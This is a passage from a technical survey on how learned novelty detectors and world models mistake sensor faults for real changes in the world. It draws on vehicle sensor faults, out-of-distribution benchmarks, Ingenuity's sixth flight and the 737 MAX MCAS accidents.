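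Detectors that predict from recent history may also raise flags after a fault has ended. Windmann and colleagues corrupted 96-hour input histories and compared seven forecasting models' predictions with the true later values. When the models forecast a power transformer's oil temperature over the next six hours, the most damaging type of fault was attenuation or noise, which multiplied the mean squared error by 5.6 to 7.5. When they forecast all seven of the transformer's readings over 96 hours, stuck or missing data increased the error most, but only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. A detector that relied on the six-hour forecast could therefore find a large mismatch between its predictions and accurate new readings.

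### Cameras, lidar and radar

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) extend the list to the main outward-facing sensors of self-driving cars: cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar (which uses radio waves). They sort faults into five categories by origin and provide software with 94 routines that insert faults into recorded driving data.

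| Category | Example | Camera routines | Lidar routines | Radar routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, ageing laser | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Rain, mud, glare | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | Sensor knocked out of alignment | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | Lost or delayed frames | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Synergistic | Cracked lens with condensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 41 | 27 | 26 |

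The counts show how many kinds of fault the software can imitate, not how often each occurs on the road.

Many hardware and environmental faults leave visible marks, such as dead pixels or a patch blocked by mud, and these can look new to a detector. Software faults vary more. One routine for simulating camera faults removes the lower half of a frame, which a detector would probably flag. Another simulates a crashed camera driver by repeating the last good frame, which looks like a quiet scene. The corresponding routine for lidar and radar delivers an empty frame instead, so a detector might flag a driver crash in those sensors but miss one in a camera.

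Delayed frames also look normal, though they can be badly out of date. The routines delay camera and lidar frames by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds and radar frames by 0.25 to 2 seconds. A car at 54 km/h travels 12 metres in 0.8 seconds and 30 metres in 2 seconds.

Calibration faults can develop without any one sensor appearing broken. If vibration slowly turns a camera on its mount, each image still shows an ordinary street, but objects no longer line up with the lidar's measurements. Synergistic faults combine two or more causes. For example, a worn lidar scanner in fog produces shifting blind spots that Possenti and colleagues consider hard to distinguish from natural variation in the scene. A novelty detector could flag these blind spots as a change in the street, or a fault monitor could classify them as part of the street and miss the fault.

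The routines imitate symptoms rather than the underlying physics, and Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors. Tests with the routines can show which faults a detector is sensitive to, but not its false alarm rate in traffic.

### Faults and performance limits

Road-vehicle engineers distinguish a broken sensor from a working sensor in conditions beyond its limits. ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. A fault can produce an error, meaning a wrong value, and the error can lead to a failure, meaning the system stops doing what it should. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance is inadequate for the situation.

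Lidar in fog is an example of a performance limit. The routine by Possenti and colleagues multiplies the strength of each laser return by exp(−2σr), where r is the distance to the object and σ measures the density of the fog. The routine defines visibility as 3.912/σ, so an object at half that distance returns only 2% of the signal it would return in clear air. The object may therefore be missing from the data even though the lidar is working as designed.

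Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262 and environmental ones to ISO 21448. They call both groups "faults" because both corrupt the sensor's output, although a working sensor in fog has no fault in the strict sense.

Rain on a lens is hard to classify under the two standards. It belongs under ISO 21448 because the camera is not broken and wiping the lens restores the picture, but a drop distorts the image much as a damaged lens would. If the water gets in through a crack, both standards apply, because a hardware fault has combined with the weather. Possenti and colleagues acknowledge that other cases, such as miscalibration from ageing, can also fall under either standard, depending on the safety analysis.

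Neither standard determines whether a novelty flag is false. A flag raised during an agent's first downpour may be due to a world novelty, while a flag raised ten minutes after the rain has stopped, because a drop is still on the lens, is due to a faux novelty. An agent cannot tell these cases apart if it knows only that its camera is not broken.

### Ingenuity's sixth flight

On 22 May 2021, a data-path fault nearly brought down NASA's Ingenuity helicopter on Mars. The helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains the fault in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. Ingenuity was supposed to climb to 10 metres, fly 150 metres southwest at 4 metres per second, take pictures while flying a short distance south, and then fly 50 metres northeast and land.

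Ingenuity tracked its motion with an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. The navigation system added up these measurements to estimate the helicopter's position, speed and tilt, and the controller adjusted the flight 500 times a second. Small errors in these estimates grow quickly, so the navigation system corrected them using a downward-facing camera that took 30 pictures a second.

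For each picture, the system read the timestamp and predicted where rocks, sand ripples and other features from earlier pictures should appear at that moment. It then compared the prediction with the actual picture and used the difference to correct its estimates. A prediction-error detector makes the same kind of comparison, but Ingenuity treated a mismatch as an error in its own estimates rather than as something new on the ground.

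About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch in the image pipeline lost a single picture. That gap alone would have mattered little, but every later picture arrived with an inaccurate timestamp. The system therefore predicted the view for the wrong moment, and the features were not in the predicted positions. NASA's account does not give the size of the timing error, but at 4 metres per second, an error of one frame interval would correspond to about 13 centimetres of travel.

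The terrain had not changed and the pictures were still usable, so a novelty detector that scored each picture by its content would have been unlikely to flag them. But the system kept correcting its estimates for what Grip calls "phantom errors", and as the controller responded to the altered estimates, Ingenuity began to speed up, slow down and tilt back and forth. This motion probably made the errors larger, since the same timing error produces a larger mismatch when the view moves faster. The helicopter rolled and pitched by more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked.

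Ingenuity still landed safely, about 5 metres from its target. Its engineers had designed the flight controller to stay stable despite considerable errors, including in timing, and the rotors, actuators and power supply met the extra demands. They had also programmed the helicopter to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent to keep its motion estimates smooth. Once the mistimed pictures stopped affecting those estimates, the oscillations ended, and Ingenuity levelled out and touched down at the planned speed. It could fly without the camera only briefly, because over a whole flight the inertial unit's errors would have taken it off course.

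## Why learned detectors flag sensor faults as novelty

Ingenuity's navigation system responded to a mismatch by correcting its own estimates, whereas a learned novelty detector flags the input as unfamiliar. Neither accounts for a fault in the sensor or the data link. Most evidence on how learned detectors respond to bad sensor data comes from image classifiers, because researchers can easily corrupt thousands of photographs and compare the scores.

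### Two kinds of shift and a single score

Researchers distinguish two kinds of departure from the training data. Semantic shift is a change in what is present, such as a ladder in a corridor that never had one. Covariate shift is a change in how familiar things appear, such as the same corridor in dim light or through a blurred lens. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines both in terms of an image x and its correct label y. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images P(x) changes, but the probability of each label given an image, P(y|x), stays the same. Under semantic shift, none of the new labels appears among the training labels.

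Many camera faults cause covariate shift, but so do changes in the world. If the corridor lights fail, the frames darken because the corridor is darker. A detector that ignored all covariate shift would raise fewer false alarms about dirty lenses, but it would also miss the lighting failure.

A score that measures only how much an input differs from familiar data has no built-in way to separate sensor faults from real changes in the world. Suppose a detector describes each image with two numbers, one for the objects in it and one for its sharpness, and familiar images average zero on both. A sharp image of a new object is at (3, 0), and a blurred image of a familiar object is at (0, 3). Both are 3 units from the average, so a detector that uses plain distance gives them the same novelty score.

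The Mahalanobis distance can make this worse because it divides each deviation by the usual variation. If the training images have a standard deviation of 2 for objects but only 0.5 for sharpness, the new object scores (3/2)² = 2.25, while the blurred familiar object scores (3/0.5)² = 36. These numbers are invented, and real networks describe an image with hundreds or thousands of numbers that mix objects and appearance, but the same problem arises whenever the training images all come from healthy cameras.

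### How much a change of appearance matters

To find out which kind of shift a detector responds to, researchers need new objects photographed in the same way as the familiar ones. Many older tests took their new objects from a different source, so a detector could do well by detecting how the sources differed. Yang and colleagues took both groups from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The familiar images come from its standard 1,000 classes, and the new ones from other classes gathered by the same procedure.

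They excluded classes that overlap with familiar ones, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also dropped all living things, whose labels overlap unpredictably, and objects that people confuse in photographs, such as violins and violas. After 20 hours of manual selection and a 6-hour review, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

Much of the apparent progress in detection disappeared on this cleaner test. ASH-B, a method that simplifies a network's internal signals, had scored an AUROC of 0.901 on an older test, compared with 0.846 for plain classifier confidence. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B scored 0.795 and confidence scored 0.798. None of the eight alternatives beat confidence by as much as 0.01.

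The detectors responded much more to appearance. For example, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a familiar class, and the classifier still recognised the bird with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, all the detectors ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the truly new images. Afterwards, ranking by confidence still placed it above 95.3% of them, but ViM, which combines a network's internal features with its class scores, placed it above only 61.6%.

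The single ostrich example is weak evidence, but the averages over 13 networks agree with it. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing undamaged images of new classes from three versions of the familiar-class images.

| Detector | Familiar photographs | Corrupted familiar images | Sketches of familiar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.464 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.318 |
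| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.263 |

An AUROC of 0.397 means a corrupted image of a familiar class gets a higher novelty score than a clean image of a new class in about 60% of pairs. An agent that investigated the highest scores first would therefore tend to examine corrupted images of familiar things before new things.

Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on five untrained networks with random weights. Because these networks have learned nothing, detectors should not rate any image as more familiar than another. The detectors did no better than chance at identifying new classes, as expected, but they rated blurred images as novel and noisy images as familiar. Some of the response to a damaged image therefore comes from how networks process blur and noise before any learning.

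### Full-spectrum benchmarks

A full-spectrum benchmark tests whether a detector can find new classes while tolerating changes in appearance. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) built one called ImageNet-FS-X in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 familiar and 500 new ones, putting related classes on opposite sides of the split, such as Dalmatians among the familiar classes and Great Pyrenees dogs among the new. They first tested detectors on ordinary photographs from both groups, then added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images to both.

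All nine detectors use CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Some also use prompts, short texts that describe what the familiar classes are not. Others first learn from a few example images of the familiar classes.

| Detector | Learns from examples | Prompts for new classes | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | no | no | 0.743 | 0.688 |
| GL-MCM | no | no | 0.754 | 0.708 |
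| NegLabel | no | yes | 0.722 | 0.685 |
| EOE | no | yes | 0.771 | 0.718 |
| CLIPN-A | no | yes | 0.771 | 0.698 |
| CoOp | yes | no | 0.766 | 0.694 |
| LoCoOp | yes | no | 0.737 | 0.684 |
| NegPrompt | yes | yes | 0.810 | 0.751 |
| IDPrompt | yes | yes | 0.674 | 0.623 |

Every detector lost between 0.04 and 0.07, even though CLIP was trained on a huge variety of images. The detectors' ranking changed little. Noda and colleagues suggest that learning from examples ties a detector to how those examples look, but the difference is small, and CLIPN-A, which uses no examples, dropped the most.

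The benchmark probably understates the effect of a broken camera, because only about one in nine of its familiar test images is corrupted and about half are ordinary photographs. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a harsher test that changes the appearance of every familiar image and leaves the new ones unchanged. On this test, fourteen existing detectors score between 0.498 and 0.690.

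The paper's own method uses an object's parts and how they fit together, which depend less on appearance. It scores about 0.80 but processes about one image a second, compared with 89 for MCM. A faster version processes 85 images a second but scores 0.683, no better than the best existing detectors.

### DART

A faulty camera damages its images of familiar and new things alike. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this situation by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression errors, to both kinds of image at the highest of five severity levels. Each batch contained familiar and new images with the same kind of damage, and the detectors had to tell them apart.

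Detectors that store information about the training images did worst. The table compares average AUROCs on undamaged and corrupted ImageNet images.

| Detector | Undamaged | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 8 detectors without stored training data | 0.819 | 0.769 |
| Average of 11 detectors with stored training data | 0.836 | 0.505 |
| ViM | 0.876 | 0.303 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.759 | 0.378 |
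| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.806 | 0.263 |
| DART | 0.961 | 0.891 |

On average, using stored training data slightly improved detection on undamaged images but reduced it to chance on corrupted ones. The three individual detectors fell well below chance, so they usually rated corrupted familiar images as more novel than corrupted new ones. Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to a reference that no longer matches the images. However, the same three detectors fell only to between 0.59 and 0.65 on CIFAR-100, a set of much smaller images.

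AUROC also does not capture the whole problem, because it measures only the order of the scores. If a developer sets the threshold on clean images and the camera then fails, most frames, both familiar and novel, could exceed it.

DART, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed reference with two moving ones. They observed that corruption shifts familiar and new images together in a network's internal description but leaves the two groups largely separate. DART keeps a prototype, or average description, for each group and updates both as images arrive. It works as follows:

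1. For the first batch, DART splits the images into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group and averages each to get the familiar and new prototypes.
2. For each later image, it measures the distance d₁ to the familiar prototype and d₂ to the new one, and computes the score 1 − d₁/(d₁ + d₂). An image 3 units from the familiar prototype and 6 from the new one scores 1 − 3/9 ≈ 0.67. High scores mean familiar.
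3. It splits the batch at the score that best separates two groups, discards outliers and averages each group again.
4. It moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards the new average, so that one bad batch has limited influence.

DART does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because blur and noise affect different layers. Every tenth batch, it also uses the classifier's confidence to check whether the prototypes have switched places, and swaps them back if they have.

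On corrupted ImageNet images, DART has an AUROC of 0.891, against 0.800 for the next-best method. When 95% of familiar images are accepted, the share of new images that pass as familiar falls from 59% to 19%. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, another method, OODD, has a higher AUROC than DART, at 0.836 against 0.777. But DART stores only 0.04 megabytes of data, while OODD stores more than 5 gigabytes in the ImageNet tests.

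These results depend on a steady supply of new images. In the main tests, half of each 200-image batch was new. In a separate test with new images of plants and animals, the AUROC was 0.965 when 50% of the batch was new, 0.939 at 20% and 0.703 at 10%. Starting with five balanced batches and updating more slowly raised the AUROC to 0.892 even when only 1% of the images were new. However, an agent rarely has balanced batches at the start.

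The office corridor almost never contains anything new. DART always divides a batch into two groups, "familiar" and "new", so it would split a batch of 200 frames even if all of them were familiar. If a loose cable corrupted some of those frames, DART could easily separate the corrupted frames from the clean ones.

DART can also fail when some images are more damaged than others. When Lee and colleagues corrupted the familiar images severely and the new ones less, the AUROC fell to 0.003 and 0.004 in two tests, so DART ranked nearly every pair of familiar and new images in the wrong order. They suspect that the classifier was less confident about the badly damaged familiar images than about the new ones, so the check for swapped prototypes failed. They consider such a difference in damage unlikely when all images come from the same surroundings, but it could occur in an agent with several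 cameras if one camera failed while a working one filmed something new.

### Should a corrupted image raise a flag?

All these tests count a flag on a corrupted familiar image as a mistake, but other researchers count it as a success. Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025), in *DisCoPatch*, treat a badly blurred photograph of a horse as out-of-distribution, even though horses are familiar, because subtle changes in image quality can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. They train their detector to tell real image patches from an autoencoder's imperfect copies, which resemble some kinds of blur. It separates corrupted from ordinary ImageNet images with an AUROC of 0.955. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also argues that detectors should catch covariate shifts that make a network unreliable.

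Researchers have not agreed on whether a detector should flag corrupted images of known classes. *COOkeD* (2025) treats them as familiar, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues for tolerance on practical grounds, since a hospital may want a model that copes with noisy images or another hospital's scans, and flagging each one is little help. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead tests a new detector on semantic and covariate shifts and counts both as things to detect.

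A compromise is to flag only the images that the classifier gets wrong. Yang and colleagues also tested detectors against this standard, and plain confidence beat all eight alternatives. When the test included corrupted familiar images, confidence had an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.707 for ViM and 0.519 for nearest neighbours. Low confidence is therefore a reasonable guide to likely mistakes, whatever causes them.

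Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, refine this idea by measuring whether a shift affects the particular model in use. Let p be the distribution of the training data, q that of the new data, and f the model's output. Their measure is

S = −E[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))]

where E is the average over the new data. The gradient ∇f(x) shows which changes to the input affect the output, and the second gradient shows the direction in which the data have shifted. If the two are at right angles, their product is zero. In a simple test with two input variables, both the measure and the model's errors peaked when the data shifted in the direction to which the model was sensitive. A score based only on how unusual the data were stayed nearly constant in all directions. A colour cast would thus raise little alarm in a model that ignores colour.

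There is a strong case for flagging corrupted images as a warning not to trust the classifier, but not as a sign that something in the corridor has changed. An agent that needs both kinds of information needs two outputs. TASTE improves the warning about the classifier, but a dirty lens and a real change can both disturb the same model.

### Surprise in a world model

Image detectors usually evaluate each picture separately, while a detector with a world model compares each observation with a prediction. A wrong sensor reading differs from the prediction, just as a correct reading of a changed world does.

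The detector by Zollicoffer and colleagues, which needs no hand-set threshold, illustrates this. Let x be the current image, h the agent's history, h₀ an empty history and z the model's estimate of the situation. The detector treats an observation as normal as long as

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical. The left side is the image's effect on the history-based estimate, and the right side is its value to a model without history.

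In an invented example, an ordinary corridor frame gives 1 on the left side of the inequality and 10 − 2 = 8 on the right, so the detector raises no flag. A scrambled frame contradicts the history, which raises the left side to 12. The frame is also a poor guide on its own, which lowers the right side to 10 − 7 = 3, so the detector raises a flag. A ladder that suddenly appears could reverse the inequality in the same way.

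In unchanged simulations with perfect sensors, the detector's false positive rate was at most 1%. When Zollicoffer and colleagues added random noise to the agent's images, they counted it as a novelty to detect, alongside longer limbs and stiffer joints. For a simulated four-legged robot, the AUROC was at least 0.99 for heavy noise, about 0.90 for longer shins and about 0.51 for stiffer joints, which is no better than chance. A simulated walker showed the opposite pattern, with 0.91 for heavy noise and at least 0.96 for changes to its thighs or the friction of the ground.

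### Hong's drifting sensors

Sudden noise is easier to notice than a slowly failing sensor. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested how fast a sensor must drift for a world model to reveal it. Hong used four simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper, and the four-legged Ant. For each robot, Hong trained a policy and a network that predicts the next observation. The prediction error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual observations.

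Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a growing error to the robot's velocity readings and left its body and surroundings unchanged. The added error after t further steps was εt, so ε sets the rate of drift. Hong tested 16 values of ε from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 runs for each condition, and used three types of detector. One monitored a smoothed average of the prediction error, another monitored its variance, and the third checked whether it exceeded a high percentile of normal errors.

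In every case, the detection rate rose steeply from near zero to near 100% as ε increased. Hong calls the turning point a detection threshold. For HalfCheetah, it lay between 0.0003 and 0.004, depending on the detector's settings. Larger prediction networks made smaller errors but did not move the threshold, because the main detector measures each error relative to that network's normal variation.

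Walker2d's detectors also raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs even when the drift was almost zero. CUSUM, a standard method that adds up small deviations over time, gave false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift.

Hong describes drift below the threshold as absorbed into normal variation. At least part of this effect may have a simpler explanation, which is that the test was too short. A drift of 0.0003 per step produces an error of only 0.21 after 700 steps, but the error would keep growing in a longer run. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which a monitor that recalibrates itself can absorb a slow enough drift forever, however large the total error becomes. This account fits Hong's experiments imperfectly because Hong's main detector compares errors with a baseline fixed before the drift began.

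#### Collapse before detection

Hopper often fell before any detector reacted. At ε = 0.05, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, when the velocity error had reached 1.25. The detectors needed about 50 steps of data, so none raised an alarm. With slower drift, just above the threshold of 0.007 to 0.012, the detectors had enough time in some runs. Very fast drift caused errors so large that the detectors reacted before the fall.

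Hong calls this failure fundamentally unmonitorable and recommends monitoring from outside the robot. That conclusion is too broad for an experiment with three types of detector. Hopper is also unusually fragile and fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift. But the result shows that an agent can fail because of a bad sensor without ever receiving a novelty flag.

#### Periodic errors

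Hong also tested a sinusoidal error, ε sin(2π × 0.01t), which repeats every 100 steps. No detector flagged it in any robot at any tested value of ε. Hong concludes that this kind of monitoring cannot detect periodic errors, because positive and negative deviations cancel out over each cycle.

The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion, because the linear error grows to 700 times ε by the end of a run, while the periodic error never exceeds ε.

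| ε | Linear error after 700 steps | Largest periodic error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 350 | 0.5 |

Hong's main numerical comparison uses HalfCheetah with ε = 0.01. The power of the prediction-error signal rose to about 202 times normal with linear drift but was 0.8 times normal with the periodic error. At that setting, the linear error reaches 7 and the periodic error only 0.01, so the difference in size alone could explain the result.

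The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. The detectors use squared prediction errors, so a deviation of −0.5 does not cancel one of +0.5. If the Walker2d detectors raise alarms in at least 12% of runs with almost no drift, a detection rate near zero under periodic error is hard to explain unless Hong subtracted those false alarms.

Detectors may still have some trouble detecting periodic errors. The most sensitive HalfCheetah detectors began to flag linear drift when it ended at about 0.2, but none flagged a periodic error that peaked at 0.5. A fair test would give both errors the same average size and run for the same length of time.

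#### What a correct detection means

Hong's experiments introduce only sensor faults. The robots' bodies, the ground and the laws of motion never change, so an agent that reported a changed world would always be wrong. Hong acknowledges that the agent can detect a change but can't identify what changed. A damaged leg or a slippery floor can also raise the prediction error, so an agent can't tell from a high error alone whether the sensor or the world has changed.

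Designers therefore have to decide in advance how an agent should interpret surprise, and they have made opposite choices. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) compares a world model's predictions with what the robot observes and the reward it receives. It treats any error more than three standard deviations from the recent average as a change, which a self-adapting robot would then try to learn. Agents that explore by seeking out prediction errors may be drawn to a noisy sensor.

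*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) treats strong surprise as a sign of sensor failure. The agent rejects the observation and acts on its world model's prediction until the readings become usable again. This protects it from a scrambled frame, but the predictions gradually become less accurate. If the surprise came from a real obstacle, the agent would be rejecting the only evidence of it.

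## What happens when an agent acts on a false flag

When an agent mistakes a sensor fault for a change in the world, the damage depends on what it does next. It may intervene immediately or retrain its model to fit the false readings. An agent rewarded for surprise may also keep returning to the fault to collect more reward.

### Intervening: the Boeing 737 MAX

An automatic intervention can be fatal when its sensor is faulty. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off West Java on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing everyone on board both aircraft. Both were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On each flight, a single faulty sensor caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly.

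MCAS compared one measurement with a threshold and acted when the measurement was too high. It was not a learned novelty detector, because it had no record of past flights and did not score how unfamiliar its input was. But a novelty detector connected directly to an agent's controls would also act when its score crossed a threshold, and a false reading could trigger a wrong action in the same way.

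The measurement was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls, or loses lift, if this angle becomes too large. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's report on the Lion Air crash, describes how MCAS worked:

1. MCAS operated only while a pilot flew manually with the flaps retracted.
2. If the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on airspeed, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser at the tail by up to 2.5° to lower the nose.
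3. Once the angle fell below a reset threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches on their control wheels. If the angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21° higher than the right from the take-off run to the end of the recording. At one point the readings were 18° and −3°. KNKT concludes that a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the left sensor.

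An error of this size also disabled the third step. If the reset threshold were 10° (an invented figure), a sensor reading 21° too high would make MCAS stop only when the true angle fell below −11°, instead of below 10° with a healthy sensor. Lowering the nose is the right response to an approaching stall, but no reasonable amount of it could bring this reading back to normal.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six and a half minutes of the flight. The captain countered each activation with the switches and kept control. The first officer then took over but made corrections that were too short, and the stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 in about 45 seconds, which pushed the nose down. By the end, a pull of 103 pounds (46 kg) on the control column could not stop the descent.

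Pilots could stop MCAS permanently by cutting the power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight, who had the same faulty sensor, did so and landed safely, but only after 12 activations and about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. The accident crew never identified the problem, and KNKT gives several reasons. The false angle also set off a stall warning and alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, which concealed the cause. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. An alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors should have appeared, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen.

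The Ethiopian sensor failed more dramatically. According to the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), both sensors gave normal values during take-off. Shortly afterwards, the left reading climbed to 74.5° in three-quarters of a second, while the right never exceeded 15.3°. A novelty detector would probably have flagged the jump, but the flag alone would not have shown whether the aircraft needed to lower its nose.

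The false angle affected the autopilot as well as MCAS. It raised the computed minimum safe speed above the aircraft's indicated speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate during the 32 seconds it was on. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS commanded nose-down trim four times, though the third command did not move the stabiliser. In the final dive, the nose pointed more than 40° below the horizon, and all 157 people on board died.

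Investigators disagree about why the sensor failed. AIN's *NTSB Finds More Problems with Final Report on ET Max Crash* (2023) reports that the Ethiopian authorities blame an electrical problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting a foreign object, most likely a bird. On either account, the airflow over the wing did not require lowering the nose.

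In both accidents, the response to a false emergency created a real one. The Ingenuity helicopter likewise tilted because it corrected for errors that didn't exist. An agent controlling a water tank can cause a real change in the same way. If the gauge reads 4 cm too high and the agent drains water until the reading is back at 120 cm, the true level falls to 116 cm.

KNKT criticises the design of MCAS for relying on a single angle-of-attack sensor. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6° to 2.5°, so two uncorrected activations could push the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. In its safety analysis, Boeing still classed an unwanted activation as "major", a category that did not require the most rigorous failure analysis. It based that rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. After the Lion Air accident,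 Boeing redesigned the way MCAS uses the angle-of-attack sensors.

### Intervening: cars that brake for nothing

Many cars and trucks brake automatically when their software detects an obstacle. A false detection can slow the vehicle suddenly when the drivers behind have no reason to expect it. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated several such cases. Its files are mostly drivers' complaints, which seldom show whether a sensor failed or the software misread good data.

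The cause is clearer in a November 2026 recall of Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* explains that the radar software can lose its settings and revert to a default that places the radar too far to the left. The truck may then treat a stationary or slow vehicle in the left lane as an obstacle in its path and brake. The radar itself works, but the perceptual operator has a wrong setting. The manufacturer, Paccar, recalled more than 6,000 trucks but estimates that 0.1% have the defect. By 4 November it had received eight reports and eight warranty claims, with no injuries.

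NHTSA's investigation of Tesla cars was much larger. It covered 695,000 cars, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), and NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 reports. Drivers complained that their cars suddenly lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speeds with nothing in front of them. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), this happened under cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance systems, not automatic emergency braking.

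The cause remains uncertain. Complaints increased after Tesla switched from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021, which might suggest that the radar had prevented false detections. But they also increased after Tesla announced a recall for phantom braking that year, so publicity may explain part of the rise. Tesla updated the software in 2022, and incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026.

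NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect. The cars had stayed in their lanes and had not stopped completely. A brief loss of speed is less dangerous than a command that returns every few seconds, as on the 737 MAX.

Other investigations involve more serious allegations. In April 2024, NHTSA expanded its inquiry into unneeded emergency braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords. Its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) says the agency opened a further analysis in January 2025, covering an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) lists 475 reports for these models, three of which allege a crash, and shows the case as pending in December 2025.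 Land Line cites a 2023 investigation into Freightliner and Western Star trucks that involved 24 reports of crashes and one of a death.

The complaints do not show how often false braking occurs, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how far the vehicles drove. They have still affected the debate about regulation. Soon after the Paccar recall, NHTSA postponed its requirement for automatic emergency braking on new passenger vehicles from 2029 to 2031, saying the technology had progressed less than expected.

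### Adapting: how a fault becomes the norm

An agent that treats a flag as a lasting change may retrain its model instead of taking action. Retraining is useful when the world has changed, but if the sensor is at fault, the model learns to treat false readings as normal. Correct readings then look new once someone repairs the sensor.

Take the water gauge again, with a true level of 120 cm and a detector that flags any reading more than 1.5 cm from its norm. The gauge develops an offset of 4 cm, so it reads 124 cm. After every reading, the agent moves the norm a tenth of the way towards what it has just received:

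m ← m + 0.1(y − m)

Here m is the norm and y is the reading. After n faulty readings, the norm is 124 − 4 × 0.9ⁿ cm. The table leaves out random noise.

| Stage | True level | Reading | Norm | Difference | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 120 | 120 | 120.0 | 0.0 | no |
| The fault begins | 120 | 124 | 120.0 | +4.0 | yes |
| After 10 faulty readings | 120 | 124 | 122.6 | +1.4 | no |
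| After 50 faulty readings | 120 | 124 | 124.0 | 0.0 | no |
| A technician repairs the gauge | 120 | 120 | 124.0 | −4.0 | yes |
| After 10 correct readings | 120 | 120 | 121.4 | −1.4 | no |

The flags stop after ten readings even though the gauge is still broken. When the technician repairs it, the detector flags the correct reading, although the water level has never changed, and the agent starts to relearn what it knew at the beginning.

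In Boult and colleagues' terms, the first flag responds to an input that really is new. The second is a detector error, because the full record contains many earlier readings of 120 cm that the adapted model no longer retains.

The second flag may also make it look as if the repair has failed, and operators cannot safely rule that out. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that mechanics had installed the day before the crash.

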